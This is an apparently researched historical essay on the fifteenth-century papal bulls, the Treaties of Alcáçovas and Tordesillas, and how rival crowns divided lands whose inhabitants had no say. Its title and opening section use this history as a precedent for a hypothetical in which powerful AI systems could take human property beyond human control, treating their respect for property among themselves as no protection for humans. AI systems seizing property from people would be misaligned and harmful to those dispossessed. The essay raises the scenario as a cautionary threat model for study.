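# The papal bulls, the Treaty of Tordesillas and discovery as a rule among rival claimants, with the question of rival AI systems

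## Iberian claims in the Atlantic before 1493

European crowns used the papal bulls of the fifteenth century, the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494) and later claims by right of discovery to try to settle which of them could take something that none of them held. Portugal and Castile faced this problem first, in the Atlantic and along the African coast, and England, France and the Dutch faced it later. People already lived on most of the lands the crowns claimed, but they took no part in the grants and treaties that divided those lands.

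People now ask the same question about AI systems. Suppose several of them, working for different owners or towards different ends, become strong enough that humans could not stop them from taking human property. One hopeful argument is that they would leave it alone because they would need property law to keep the peace among themselves and could not easily break it for humans only. The crowns are a discouraging precedent, because they cared a good deal about title among themselves but gave each other title to much land that belonged to other people.

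### Title, possession and dominium

In a hypothetical case, a Portuguese captain sights an inhabited island, records its position and sails on. Months later, a Castilian captain lands there and builds a fort on the beach. Both crowns are claimants, since each asserts a right to the island against the other. The villagers are the holders, since they already live there. Portugal can plead discovery, meaning that its ship was the first from Europe to find the island. Castile can plead effective possession, meaning actual occupation or control, though it so far holds only the beach. Both crowns want title, a right to the land that they can expect others to recognise. Portugal could win its dispute with Castile and still be unable to explain to the villagers why it had any right to the island.

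The villagers' own right, if they had one, was what medieval lawyers called dominium, a Latin word that covered both ownership and lordship. The Ames Foundation's *Political Ideas of the Thirteenth Century* includes a chronicler's story from about 1220 in which the emperor Frederick Barbarossa, riding between two jurists, asked them whether he was *dominus* of the world. Bulgarus replied that he was not, as far as property went, but Martinus replied that he was and received the emperor's horse. Later lawyers mostly agreed with Bulgarus. Accursius, who compiled the standard commentary on Roman law, accepted that everything might be the prince's for protection and jurisdiction, but insisted that his own book belonged to him. A king who acquired dominium over the island might therefore become the villagers' ruler, the owner of their fields, or both.

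A papal bull was a formal letter from the pope, named after the lead seal (*bulla*) that hung from it. A bull is usually known by the opening words of its main text, as Modrow and Smith explain in *The Papal Bull Inter Caetera of May 4, 1493*, so two quite different bulls can share a name.

Quarrelling kings turned to the pope because he stood outside both kingdoms and had the power to punish. He could excommunicate a person, which cut that person off from the sacraments, or place a town under interdict, which stopped most of its religious services. A king who wanted to trade in Africa also needed the pope's permission, even if he had no rival there. A church council in 1179 had forbidden Christians to sell arms, iron or building timber to Muslims, and some later popes banned all trade with unbelievers and then granted licences as exceptions.

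### The Canaries and Guinea

An early papal grant of the Canary Islands did not settle who owned them. In 1344 Luis de la Cerda, an admiral of France with Castilian royal blood, told Pope Clement VI that he wished to convert the islanders to Christianity. Clement granted him the islands and crowned him Prince of Fortunia at Avignon. This was a papal donation, a pope's grant of lands or of the exclusive right to acquire them. The kings of Portugal and Castile each considered the islands his own, but they agreed to stand aside and help Luis. He never took possession of the islands. Portugal and Castile resumed their dispute, popes issued bulls in favour of one and then the other, and the parties were still arguing their cases before the Council of Basel in 1435.

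Guinea, the African coast south of the Sahara, mattered more because it was profitable. Portugal had captured Ceuta, in Morocco, in 1415. Ships sent out by Prince Henry, later known as the Navigator, passed Cape Bojador in 1434, and in 1441 the Portuguese brought home the first slaves and gold dust from beyond it. Two years later the Portuguese crown forbade anyone to sail past the cape without Henry's licence. Castile responded that Africa and the Canaries had both belonged to the Visigothic kings, whose heirs the Castilian kings claimed to be, although the Visigothic kingdom had fallen more than seven hundred years before.

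In April 1454 the king of Castile complained that a Portuguese captain had seized an Andalusian ship within a league of Cádiz as it returned from Guinea. His ambassadors threatened war unless Portugal gave up the "conquest" of Guinea, which they said was Castile's. Conquest here meant the right to conquer, which a king could hold before he had conquered anything. Alfonso V of Portugal replied mildly that the conquest was his, and that both sides should keep the peace until they had established whose it was. The Castilian king died that July. His successor was weak and was soon negotiating to marry Alfonso's sister, so it was a good time for Alfonso to appeal to the pope.

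### The bulls of 1452 and 1455

Alfonso already had one bull, *Dum diversas*, of 18 June 1452. In it, Pope Nicholas V permitted him to "invade, search out, capture, and subjugate the Saracens and pagans", to take their kingdoms and property, and "to reduce their persons into perpetual servitude", in the translation in the Searchable Museum's *Present to Past*. The bull named no region and excluded no other Christian king, so it gave him no advantage over Castile. It affected only the people he was permitted to conquer. Popes could take a different position, as Nicholas's immediate predecessor, Eugenius IV, had done. Eugenius had tried to protect Canary islanders who accepted Christianity from slavery, and had worried that fear of capture would keep the rest from converting.

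*Romanus pontifex*, of 8 January 1455, was also aimed at other Christians. (Some writers date it to 1454, because papal clerks began the year on 25 March.) Nicholas now tied the earlier powers to Ceuta and the coast from Cape Bojador through all Guinea and further south. The right of conquest there belonged to Alfonso, his successors and Henry, "and not to any others". Portugal obtained suzerainty, or overlordship, over what it had taken and would take beyond the cape, according to EGO's *The Bull Romanus Pontifex (1455)*, an entry in an online history of Europe. This may understate the grant, because Nicholas also let the king dispose of these places as he would his own property, so Alfonso received dominium in both of its senses.

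The bull barred other Catholics from sailing, trading or fishing in those waters without a Portuguese licence. A person who did so incurred excommunication, and a town incurred an interdict. Offenders could not obtain absolution until they had compensated Alfonso or come to terms with him, so the king had a say in when they could return to the Church. The penalties took effect two months after the bull was posted on the church doors in Lisbon, so a sailor from Seville could be excommunicated under a bull he had never had the chance to read. Nicholas warned that intruders might sell iron and arms to the infidels or teach them navigation. He also already meant the ban partly to keep the peace between claimants, since he expected intruders' quarrels with Alfonso to lead to hatred and war among Christians.

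Nicholas applied the terms of 1452 to the people of Guinea again, including perpetual slavery. He noted with approval that many Guineans had been brought to Portugal, some by force and some by barter or purchase, and that a large number had become Christians. But he also allowed the Portuguese to trade and make contracts with the infidels, as long as the goods were not iron tools, timber, rope, ships or armour. These permissions are hard to reconcile, because buying goods from someone means recognising that he owns them. Nicholas let Alfonso choose whether to trade with an African merchant as an owner or seize him as a slave.

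In 1456 the next pope, Calixtus III, issued a bull called *Inter caetera*. It confirmed the bull of 1455 and gave the Order of Christ, the military order that Henry governed, jurisdiction in church matters through Guinea and "all the way to the Indians". Modrow and Smith, following the historian William Henry Scott, describe it as a grant of the right of conquest as far as the Indies, which is broader than the text. Historians still disagree about which Indians Calixtus meant. They may have been the subjects of Prester John, a legendary Christian king whom Europeans placed sometimes in Africa and sometimes in Asia.

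### Could non-Christians hold dominium?

Church lawyers had been arguing for two centuries about whether the villagers on the island had any right that a king needed to overcome. Pope Innocent IV, a lawyer himself, held in the mid-thirteenth century that unbelievers could lawfully own property and govern themselves, because God had made the earth for all rational creatures. A pope might send them missionaries, and might authorise a war if their rulers turned the missionaries away, but unbelief alone was no ground for taking their land. His pupil Hostiensis, later a cardinal, held that dominium had passed from unbelievers to the faithful with the coming of Christ, so unbelievers held nothing by right. In a comment that the Ames Foundation reproduces, Hostiensis also wrote that, sin excepted, the pope can do almost anything that God can. A king therefore needs a grievance against the villagers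 to take the island on Innocent's view, but only permission on Hostiensis's. Nicholas did not endorse either view. His phrase "enemies of Christ" suits a war fought over a grievance, and he could have supplied one for Morocco. But his grant also covered pagans who, by his own account, had never come under the influence of Islam, and he mentioned no particular injury that they had done to anyone, which fits Hostiensis's view better.

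### War, treaty and a third bull

The bull of 1455 did not keep Castile out of Guinea. In 1475 Alfonso of Portugal invaded Castile and became betrothed to Joanna, Queen Isabella's rival for the Castilian throne. During the war, Castilian ships began trading in Guinea in earnest. Isabella and her husband Ferdinand still took the threat of excommunication seriously enough to tell their ambassadors in Rome to get permission for the trade. The war spread to the Canaries, where the Portuguese helped the islanders against the Castilians.

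The two sides made peace at Alcáçovas, in Portugal, on 4 September 1479. Ferdinand and Isabella promised not to disturb Portugal in the trade and lands of Guinea, with its gold mines, or in Madeira, the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. The promise also covered any other islands that anyone might find or conquer "from the Canary Islands down toward Guinea". They left the conquest of the Moroccan kingdom of Fez to Portugal. In return Castile got the Canaries, "acquired or to be acquired".

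Each crown gained these things only against the other. The negotiators set a fine of 300,000 gold doblas for a breach. They also swore, on behalf of their monarchs, that neither side would ask the pope for release from the oath or use a release he offered unasked. Evidently both crowns had learned how easily a rival could get a new document from the pope. The crowns enforced the treaty themselves rather than leaving this to the Church. In April 1480 Alfonso ordered his captains to seize foreign ships they met inside the treaty limits and throw the crews into the sea.

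The negotiators did not mention the inhabitants in the articles on Guinea and the islands, except by implication in phrases like "to be acquired". Tenerife was on Castile's list, but its people still held it in 1479 and would hold it into the 1490s. The Portuguese had helped Canary islanders against Castile a few years before 1479, but the islanders lost this ally when the two claimants made peace.

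The treaty with Castile could not bind other Christians, so Portugal went back to Rome. On 21 June 1481 Sixtus IV issued *Aeterni regis*, which confirmed the treaty's Guinea clause and the bulls of Nicholas and Calixtus, and extended to all other Christians the prohibition Castile had already accepted. Sixtus changed nothing for the inhabitants, since confirming the bull of 1455 preserved the powers of conquest and enslavement that went with it. Modrow and Smith quote Scott's remark that the pope was granting what naval artillery had already decided. That seems right about the order of events, since both crowns had accepted the settlement before Sixtus confirmed it. In 1455 the pope had ruled before the crowns reached a settlement, and Castile had carried on trading.

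### Columbus at Lisbon

On 4 March 1493 storms drove Christopher Columbus into the mouth of the Tagus, near Lisbon, as he returned from his first Atlantic voyage for Ferdinand and Isabella. Portugal was Castile's rival in the Atlantic. Five days later he met John II, Alfonso's son and now king of Portugal, and told him that he had come from Cipango (Japan) and Antilia. John replied that under the treaty with Castile the conquest belonged to him. Columbus said that he had not seen the treaty and knew only that his sovereigns had told him to keep away from the ports of Guinea and from La Mina, the Portuguese fort on the Gold Coast.

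John's claim depended on how the treaty was read, because it covered the area from the Canaries down towards Guinea but set no western limit. Columbus's islands lay farther south than the Canaries, so the clause covered them if it was read by latitude, but not if it described only the African coast and its waters, which were an ocean away. John had some reason to take the wider view, since Europeans of the time supposed that the Ocean Sea lay mostly towards the equator, and Portuguese kings regarded it as theirs. In 1475 and again in 1486 they had granted their subjects Antilia, an island that does not exist. Scott, whom Modrow and Smith also quote on this point, goes further than John did and holds that Ferdinand broke his oath and defied excommunication by sending Columbus at all. The orders about Guinea and La Mina count against that, since they suggest that Ferdinand and Isabella read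 the treaty as being about Africa and took care to keep it.

The dispute was over which crown had the right to acquire the islands. In the surviving accounts of the exchange, neither John nor Columbus asked whether the islands belonged to the people living on them. Ferdinand and Isabella had bound themselves not to ask a pope to release them from the treaty, but asking for a grant of their own was arguably different. Within weeks they sought one from Alexander VI, a Spaniard, who responded with the bulls of 1493.

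## The papal grants of 1493

Ferdinand and Isabella asked Alexander VI for islands that he did not own and that few people in Europe had heard of. The request made sense only if the pope had authority over kings and could decide which of them received which lands. If he did, a crown's title would depend on his grant, and it would matter much less whose ship had arrived first.

### The case for a judge above the crowns

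Dawson gave the best defence of this idea in *The Lines of Demarcation of Pope Alexander VI*, which he read to the Royal Society of Canada in 1899. Venezuela had recently relied on one of Alexander's bulls in a boundary dispute with Britain, and the London *Times* had found this comical. Dawson thought the bull had been good law in its day. Western Europe was still Catholic, and its rulers kept representatives in Rome. Any rule between kingdoms had to come from Roman law or church law, and no court knew more about either than the pope's. Bishops had to visit Rome and report, so the pope was well informed about geography. He could excommunicate a king who disobeyed him. He also had no sailors, so he could not discover islands and claim them for himself. Dawson called this a court of consensual jurisdiction, one whose power to decide a dispute comes from the parties' agreement to bring it there.

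Dawson could also point out that the alternative was not obviously better. Jeremy Bentham praised the bull because he thought the rules about discovery and occupation were so muddled. The legal historian Henry Maine doubted that Alexander's line was any more absurd than the rule that replaced it. Under that rule, a king could gain half a continent because his servants had followed the steps by which a Roman acquired something he could cover with his hand.

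The two crowns had a good reason to accept the pope's ruling, but the islanders had none. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian of the next century, made this objection, and Dawson reports it fairly. Vitoria held that Christ's own dominion was spiritual, so the pope could hardly give away the lands of people who were not even Christians. He added that discovery gave the Spaniards no more right to the Indies than the Indians would have had to Spain if they had discovered it.

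Even between the crowns, Dawson's argument works only if Pope Alexander was neutral and both crowns had agreed to let him decide. The four bulls he issued in 1493 are good evidence on both points.

### False dates

| Bull | Date on the document | Month of issue | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inter caetera* | 3 May | April | Gave Castile the lands its envoys had found or would find |
| *Inter caetera* | 4 May | June | Replaced this with everything beyond a line in the Atlantic |
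| *Eximiae devotionis* | 3 May | July | Gave Castile the privileges that Portugal had in Africa |
| *Dudum siquidem* | 26 September | September | Extended the grant to India and cancelled unused grants to others |

The Belgian historian H. Vander Linden worked out the real order of the bulls in 1916, using marks that the pope's clerks had left on the documents and in their registers. After an official drafted a bull, the head of the papal scribes' office wrote his name on the draft, along with the first letters of the month in which work on issuing it began. Teaching Legal History's *The Bull Inter Caetera (1493)*, a translation of the bull of 3 May, keeps these notes at the foot, with "April" followed by B. Capotius and several other names.

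Each head served for three months, and Capotius had the job from April to June. According to the diary of the pope's master of ceremonies, Capotius was ill in early June. The bull of 4 May has the mark for June and the name of a colleague who was standing in for him. *Eximiae devotionis* has the mark for July and the name of his successor. Because the names fit the months, the marks are very unlikely to be clerical errors. The mark on the bull of 3 May is not hard to explain, since a bull took at least twelve days to issue, but the marks on the other two are weeks later than the dates of the bulls.

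Nobody knows why the clerks backdated the bulls. One effect was to make a claim that Castile first pressed in the summer look as old as the original grant.

### The bull of 3 May

Alexander began by praising Ferdinand and Isabella for taking Granada from the Muslims. He then gave them and their successors in Castile all the unknown lands that their envoys had discovered or would discover, together with "cities, camps, places, and villages". He said nobody had asked him to do this. This was a standard formula, and it was untrue. He "invested" them with the lands, as an overlord invests a vassal with a fief, and made them lords with full power and jurisdiction.

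The grant excluded any land that a Christian owner had ever actually possessed, and it did not take away any right that a Christian prince had already acquired. The second limit helped John II, whose claim rested on a treaty and earlier bulls. He could argue that these had given him a right even to islands where no Portuguese had landed.

Anyone who went to Castile's islands without a licence, to trade or for any other reason, was automatically excommunicated. But the ban applied to a place only after Castile's envoys had found it, so a Portuguese captain could still sail west to look for other islands. Modrow and Smith think this is why the bull could not satisfy the Spanish monarchs, who feared a race that Portugal was better placed to win. *Spanish Colonial Sovereignty over the Philippine Islands*, which follows William Henry Scott here, adds that the bull was a private communication and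 set no boundary to Portugal's area.

Near the end of the first bull, Alexander granted Castile every privilege that earlier popes had given the kings of Portugal for their discoveries in Africa, without listing them, as though he had copied them out word for word. They included the powers of conquest and perpetual enslavement in the bulls of 1452 and 1455, so a lawyer for Castile could find a right to enslave the islanders in the Portuguese bulls. Alexander left the clause granting these privileges out of the bull of 4 May and issued it separately as *Eximiae devotionis*. That bull mostly repeated what the first had already granted, though *Spanish Colonial Sovereignty over the Philippine Islands* treats it as closing loopholes in the first.

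### The line

The pope's secretary sent the bull of 3 May to Spain on 17 May. By then Ferdinand and Isabella were starting to negotiate with John, and they learned that he meant to keep whatever lay to the south and in the Ocean Sea. Columbus was planning to sail south on his next voyage, so the monarchs asked Rome for a more favorable bull.

In the new version, translated in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Inter caetera by Pope Alexander VI (May 4, 1493)*, Alexander gave Castile all islands and mainlands, found or still to be found, beyond a line from the North Pole to the South Pole. The line was to be a hundred leagues "towards the west and south" of any of the Azores or Cape Verde Islands.

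This description of the line is strange because a line from pole to pole cannot pass to the south of an island. "Any of the islands" is also ambiguous, because the two groups lie at different longitudes. The easternmost of the Azores is about as far west as the westernmost of the Cape Verde Islands. If a league is roughly six kilometres, measuring from the westernmost Cape Verde island puts the line at about 31° west, almost exactly at the westernmost Azores, which Portugal already had. Measuring from the westernmost Azores puts it at about 38° west.

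Vander Linden had a convincing explanation for "south". Other bulls of the same months describe Castile's lands as lying towards the west "and the ocean sea". Europeans placed that sea mostly to the south, so whoever revised the text for Columbus's second voyage could replace "the ocean sea" with "south" with little change in meaning. The reviser then used the same two directions to locate the line, where they made no sense.

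The reviser was probably working from Spanish instructions, and the line was probably Columbus's idea. On 28 May, before the clerks in Rome had started on the new bull, Ferdinand and Isabella confirmed Columbus's privileges in a document that claimed the whole ocean west of a line through the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, which they said they had had marked themselves. In September they wrote to Columbus about the line he had said should go into the pope's bull. The new text also included an added compliment to Columbus, calling him "a man assuredly worthy and of the highest recommendations", and Vander Linden suspected that Columbus had asked for it.

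The reason for choosing a hundred leagues is less clear. Weckmann and Heffernan, in *Alexandrine Bulls*, say that Columbus believed the stars, the air and the sea all changed at that distance from the Azores. Vander Linden doubted that this belief had guided him.

Moving from a list of finds to a line also changed the other clauses. Portuguese captains now risked excommunication for sailing beyond the line, even to look for islands that no Castilian had seen, and Alexander explicitly extended the threat to persons of "even imperial and royal" rank. He still protected other Christian princes, but only in places they had actually possessed by Christmas 1492, before Columbus returned. He dropped the promise to leave their other rights alone. John's treaty and bulls therefore gave him no rights west of the line except where the Portuguese had taken possession by that date.

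In this bull, Alexander made grants only to Ferdinand and Isabella and never mentioned Portugal. Encyclopedia Virginia is wrong to say that he gave Portugal everything east of the line. The monarchs sent Columbus a certified copy of the bull on 4 August and told him to take it with him so that he could show it in every land.

### India and effective possession

Columbus thought he had reached the edge of Asia, and the Portuguese hoped to get there soon by going round Africa. This raised the question of what would happen if Castilians reached India by sailing west. In *Dudum siquidem*, Alexander settled it in Castile's favour by extending the grant to lands its ships reached by sailing west or south, even if those lands were in the east and belonged to India.

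He also revoked earlier grants of the same regions to kings, princes, *infantes* (royal sons) and military orders. The list seems to describe Alfonso V, Prince Henry and the Order of Christ, who had received the bulls of 1455 and 1456. An older grant survived only where it had taken effect through "actual and real possession". A past voyage there by the holder or his envoys was not enough.

This is an early statement of the rule that effective possession overrides discovery, an argument later claimants would use against Spain. Alexander applied the rule only to Castile's rivals. Castile had neither discovered nor taken possession of India, but could hold a papal grant of whatever parts of it Castilian ships might one day reach. Weckmann and Heffernan, who are otherwise fairly mild in their criticism of the bulls, call this one unreasonable and say that Ferdinand had "used the pope".

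### What Alexander wrote about the inhabitants

Alexander knew that people lived on the islands. In both versions of *Inter caetera* he described "very many peoples living in peace", who reportedly wore no clothes and ate no meat. Columbus's men said the islanders believed in one God in heaven and seemed ready to become Catholics. Alexander accused them of no wrongdoing, so Castile had no ground for taking their land under Innocent IV's view of dominium. Justifying the grant required something closer to Hostiensis's view that unbelievers held nothing by right.

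The exception for Christian princes fits this. At Christmas 1492 the islanders were in actual possession of their islands by any ordinary standard, and Castile had not yet built the one small fort that Alexander mentioned. But the exception protected only Christian possessors, so under its terms the islands were free to give away. English kings later put much the same exception into their charters.

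In return for the grant, Alexander ordered the monarchs, "in virtue of holy obedience", to convert the inhabitants by sending learned and God-fearing men to teach them the Catholic faith and good morals. Weckmann and Heffernan describe this as a condition of the grant. If so, it was a weak one, because Alexander set no penalty for neglecting it and did not say that the lands would revert to the Church. By contrast, a merchant who landed without a licence was immediately excommunicated.

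He was also unclear about how conversion was meant to relate to conquest. In his opening lines, he hoped to see barbarous nations "overthrown and brought to the faith itself". Modrow and Smith translate the last part as bringing them *back* to the faith, because the Latin verb, *reducere*, suggests a return. That would be an odd way to describe converting people who had never heard of Christianity, though it may only be a stock phrase.

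Spaniards later read the bulls in opposite ways. Avalos (2014), in *Pope Alexander vi, Slavery and Voluntary Subjection*, quotes Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, the best-known defender of the conquest, who took Alexander to have urged the kings to subdue the barbarians first. Sepúlveda argued that preachers could not be sent to them otherwise. But a group of theologians and jurists that Ferdinand convened in 1513 had already used the bull, together with Isabella's will, to support the Indians' freedom. In her will, Isabella had asked that the Indians and their goods be treated well, as those of free persons.

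### The grant of 1497

Some Catholic historians have argued that Alexander never meant to authorise conquest without consent. Their evidence is a letter, *Ineffabilis et summi patris*, which he sent to Manuel I of Portugal on 1 June 1497, a few weeks before Vasco da Gama sailed for India. In it he mentioned peoples who might willingly accept the king as their lord. Ludwig von Pastor, who wrote a long history of the popes, thought the same condition was implicit in the bulls of 1493. Joel Panzer repeated the argument in a 1996 book on the popes and slavery.

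Alexander's letter does not support the view that the papal grants depended on the islanders' consent. In it he gave Manuel "full and free" power to conquer the kingdoms of the infidels, a part that Vander Linden complained Pastor had missed. Avalos, who translated the whole letter, also concluded that Manuel could conquer the peoples he met whether they agreed or not. According to Avalos, Panzer had mistaken the passage that sets out the situation for the one that contains the pope's orders. If the grants had depended on consent, the bulls would have been a form of preemption, giving Castile the exclusive right to approach the islanders, who could still have refused.

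Avalos adds that agreeing to submit did not guarantee freedom. Castile's thirteenth-century law code listed three ways of becoming a slave: capture in war as an enemy of the faith, birth to a slave mother, and letting oneself be sold. Vitoria, whom Avalos also quotes, doubted that consent could be genuine in these conditions. He wrote that fear and ignorance spoil any choice, and that armed Spaniards were putting the question to a frightened, unarmed crowd they had surrounded.

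Alexander did protect the rights of Christian princes in 1497. According to a summary by the Portuguese state archive, which Avalos reprints, Manuel could keep what he conquered from infidels without prejudice to any Christian prince who had a right to it. Castile could presumably have cited *Dudum siquidem* as evidence of such a right in India. Both crowns now had a grant from Alexander that they could cite against each other there.

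### Arbiter, judge or instrument

Alexander addressed all four bulls to Ferdinand and Isabella alone, and Portugal had not agreed to let him decide, so he was not an arbiter between Castile and Portugal. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, wrote in the early seventeenth century that the two had chosen him as one. Pastor agreed, and counted the peaceful settlement of the boundary among the glories of the papacy.

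Dawson's version, in which the pope was a standing judge who stepped in to keep the peace, can hold even if Portugal signed nothing in 1493, but it requires Alexander to have acted like a judge, and he did not. He changed his ruling repeatedly within six months, each time to Castile's advantage, and took the most important change from a text that Castile had largely written. He also had personal ties to Ferdinand, although Dawson quoted the historian James Bryce on how popes were free from the influence of "place, or blood or personal interest". Alexander was from Valencia, in Ferdinand's kingdom of Aragon, and Ferdinand had let him collect Spanish bishoprics. He had no ships, as Dawson said, but he had children to provide for, and Ferdinand had made his eldest son a duke. That son had since died, and in August 1493 Alexander married the next one to the dead man's fiancée, who was Ferdinand's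 cousin. Alexander also had reason to placate Spain, because on 25 April he had joined an alliance against the king of Naples, whom Spain supported. In May he told his envoy in Spain to stress how hard he was trying to please the monarchs in everything.

Weckmann and Heffernan trace the grant to an older idea, which they call the omni-insular doctrine. The Donation of Constantine, an eighth-century forgery, recorded a supposed gift from the emperor Constantine to the popes that included various islands. Papal officials extended this into a claim to islands in general. Urban II gave away Corsica and the Lipari Islands in 1091, and later popes granted others in return for feudal tribute. The doctrine covered Scandinavia, which people thought was an island, and the Canaries in 1344.

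This helps explain why nobody in Rome seems to have found the request strange. It explains less well what Alexander thought he was doing. He based his power on God, Saint Peter and his position as Christ's vicar, and did not mention Constantine. He also asked for no tribute. The June revision removed the word "invest", which would have suited a feudal lord of islands, and added "mainlands" throughout.

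Another historian, Ernest Nys, argued that the bulls conferred no sovereignty at all. That is hard to reconcile with the text, in which Alexander made the monarchs lords with full power and jurisdiction. Vander Linden's reading, that the bulls were one-sided grants and Alexander was an instrument of the monarchs who received them, fits the evidence best.

Ferdinand and Isabella took great trouble over the wording of the grants, even though they held that they had no superior in worldly matters. They probably did so because Portugal already had papal bulls, and only a pope could cancel them. This made Alexander useful to a claimant without making him a judge. It also made his grants insecure, since another pope could restore what he had revoked.

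The Holy See has since played down the grants. ICT News' *The Holy See's Whopper of a Falsehood at the UN*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that in 2015 Archbishop Tomasi told a United Nations committee that the Treaty of Tordesillas had "effectively" made *Inter caetera* "inoperative". That is fair as regards the line between Spanish and Portuguese claims. But the two crowns could change only what they had settled between themselves, and Spanish officials went on invoking the pope's gift when addressing the inhabitants long after 1494.

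John II did not accept that a pope could settle the matter without his consent. He openly prepared for war, and on 18 August 1493, more than a month before the date of *Dudum siquidem*, he and the Spanish monarchs opened formal talks on their own boundary.

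## The Treaty of Tordesillas and its line

A crown could also get title without a pope, by persuading its rival to promise not to contest it. On this view, it hardly matters who arrived first. Castile owns an island, as far as Portugal is concerned, because Portugal has agreed that it does. Lawyers call the simplest promise of this kind a quitclaim. The person making it gives up whatever right he may have in a thing, without saying that he or anyone else had one.

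Ferdinand, Isabella and John II exchanged promises of roughly this kind through their envoys at Tordesillas, in Castile, on 7 June 1494. A promise binds only the people who make it, so a king of France could ignore this one. Neither crown could give the other what belonged to the inhabitants, who had promised nothing. Still, the negotiators wrote as though they were handing out land. Everything on one side of a line in the Atlantic would "belong to, and remain in the possession of, and pertain forever to" Portugal, and everything on the other side would belong to Castile on the same terms.

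### What each crown wanted

Castile wanted Columbus's islands and an open route west to Asia. Portugal wanted to keep Guinea and to finish the sea route round Africa, where Bartolomeu Dias had passed the Cape of Good Hope in 1488. John had first asked for a line running east and west through the Canaries, with everything south of it for Portugal, which would have given him Columbus's islands as well. When Castile refused, he accepted a line running north and south, but not at the hundred leagues that Alexander VI had chosen.

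Historians still disagree about his reasons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*. The best explanation is the wind, which blows from the southeast south of the equator, so a ship bound from the Cape Verde Islands to the Cape of Good Hope does best to sail far out into the Atlantic before turning back east. Alexander's line left little room for this, and a captain who strayed across it without Castile's licence risked excommunication. Madrid's Naval Museum also stresses the Cape route in *Ratification of the Treaty of Tordesillas*, and describes the treaty as in practice a guarantee that Spaniards would not interfere with that route.

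Some historians suspect that John already knew about Brazil. If he did, he had a good reason to object to the pope's line, because on one reading of the bull it ran at about 31° west and left all of Brazil on the Spanish side. But nobody has found a record of a Portuguese landing there before 1500, and John needed the sea room anyway.

The concession was a small one for Castile, which gave up 270 leagues of ocean where it knew of no land. In return, John dropped his claim to the islands. The negotiators may have chosen the new line because it lay about halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Hispaniola, where Columbus had left his first settlers.

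The two crowns were dividing water that Alexander had granted to Castile alone, and they had not asked him first. A lawyer could have reconciled the treaty with the bull by treating the treaty as a permanent licence from Castile, since the pope had forbidden only people without such a licence to cross his line. The negotiators did not attempt this. They cited no bull in the clauses that divide the ocean, and wrote that they were settling a controversy "for the sake of peace and concord".

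### The terms

The line was to run from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The parties could measure the distance in degrees or in any other way they thought best. Each crown promised to send no ships to the other's side to explore, trade or conquer. If a captain found land there anyway, his king had to surrender it immediately.

The surrender clause made discovery much less important as a ground of title between the two crowns. A Castilian could be the first European to reach a beach and gain nothing for Castile if the beach was on Portugal's side of the line. The crowns now had to establish where the land was instead of who had arrived first.

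Castilian ships had to cross Portugal's part of the ocean to reach their own. The negotiators let them cross freely in both directions if they kept to a direct course, except when bad weather forced them off it. Anything they found on the way went to Portugal.

The treaty made a temporary exception because Columbus was away on his second voyage and might have found land that nobody in Spain had heard about. If Castilian ships discovered land east of the line by 20 June 1494, Portugal would get it if it lay within the first 250 leagues from the Cape Verde Islands, and Castile would get it if it lay in the remaining 120. After that date, the whole 370 leagues would be Portugal's. The exception lasted only thirteen days, so neither crown had time to send out a ship to exploit it. The 120-league strip crosses the north coast of Brazil, but Columbus spent those days off the south coast of Cuba,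 and the strip went to Portugal.

The parties also planned a joint voyage to find the line. Within ten months each would send one or two caravels, or more if they agreed, to Grand Canary, carrying pilots, sailors and "astrologers" (men who knew astronomy and geography). Each side would send the same number of experts and put some of them aboard the other's ships. They would sail together to the Cape Verde Islands and then due west for 370 leagues, agree that they had reached the line, and sign a document saying so. If the line crossed land, the two crowns would build a tower where it first touched the shore and a row of markers beyond the tower.

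The envoys repeated the oath from the Treaty of Alcáçovas not to seek or use a papal release from the agreement. They also kept that treaty's fine and agreed that paying it would not end the obligation. Although they had ruled out a papal release, they asked the pope to confirm the treaty and punish anyone who broke it.

The pope confirmed the treaty only after twelve years, when Portugal already knew that the line gave it land in Brazil. Pedro Álvares Cabral had landed there, at about 16° south, in April 1500 on his way to India. Manuel I, John's successor, then asked Julius II to confirm the treaty. Julius replied in January 1506 that he had no certain knowledge of the facts. He left it to the archbishop of Braga and the bishop of Viseu to approve the agreement if they found it to be as Manuel described. Both men were Portuguese, and the archbishop had just led Manuel's embassy to Rome.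 In recounting the dispute, Julius mentioned an earlier papal grant to Portugal but left out Alexander's grants to Castile. This was hardly a judge's ruling, and the crowns had done without papal confirmation since 1494. On this point, the view that their title came from their own agreement fits the record much better than the view that it came from Rome.

### A line nobody could find

The joint voyage never took place. A navigator in 1494 could find his latitude from the height of the Pole Star or the noon sun. But he could find his longitude only if he knew the time at home as well as on board, and no clock could keep time reliably at sea until the eighteenth century. In *The History of Micronesia*, a collection of documents that includes the treaty, Levesque remarks that the lawyers had set the navigators a task for which the science did not yet exist.

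In May 1495 Ferdinand and Isabella signed an agreement to postpone the voyage. They now thought the experts should agree on a method before leaving, to avoid quarrels at sea, and that sending ships before anyone had found land near the line would be "quite useless". Experts from both sides would meet on the frontier that September. After that, either crown could demand a survey within ten months if it found land that the line might cross. In the meantime the crowns would order mapmakers to show the line on all sea charts. The crowns carried out almost none of this, and apparently neither king planned another expedition to find the line until 1512.

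Even on paper, anyone placing the line had to decide how long a league was. Pilots reckoned in leagues to a degree, meaning a degree measured along the equator. Degrees of longitude get narrower towards the poles, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, so the formula is:

degrees west = 370 / (n × cos latitude)

Here *n* is the number of leagues to a degree at the equator. The parallel of 16° north runs through the Cape Verde Islands, and the cosine of 16° is about 0.961. Iberian pilots commonly used either 17½ or 16⅔ leagues for *n*. With 17½, a degree at that latitude is 16.8 leagues wide, and 370 leagues come to about 22.0°. With 16⅔, they come to about 23.1°. A pilot using 16⅔ would therefore put the line more than a degree further west than one using 17½, even if neither made a mistake.

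The negotiators also failed to say which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from. Another encyclopedia entry, *Tordesillas, Treaty of*, gives the width of the group as 60 leagues. On a modern map, the western end of Santo Antão is at about 25.4° west and the eastern end of Boa Vista at about 22.7°. The table combines the two choices and adds the opinion of Jaime Ferrer, whom the Spanish crown consulted, that 370 leagues made only 18°.

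| Leagues to a degree | 370 leagues at 16° north | Line from Santo Antão | Line from Boa Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16⅔ | 23.1° | 48.5° W | 45.8° W |
| 17½ | 22.0° | 47.4° W | 44.7° W |
| About 21.4 (implied by Ferrer) | 18° | 43.4° W | 40.7° W |

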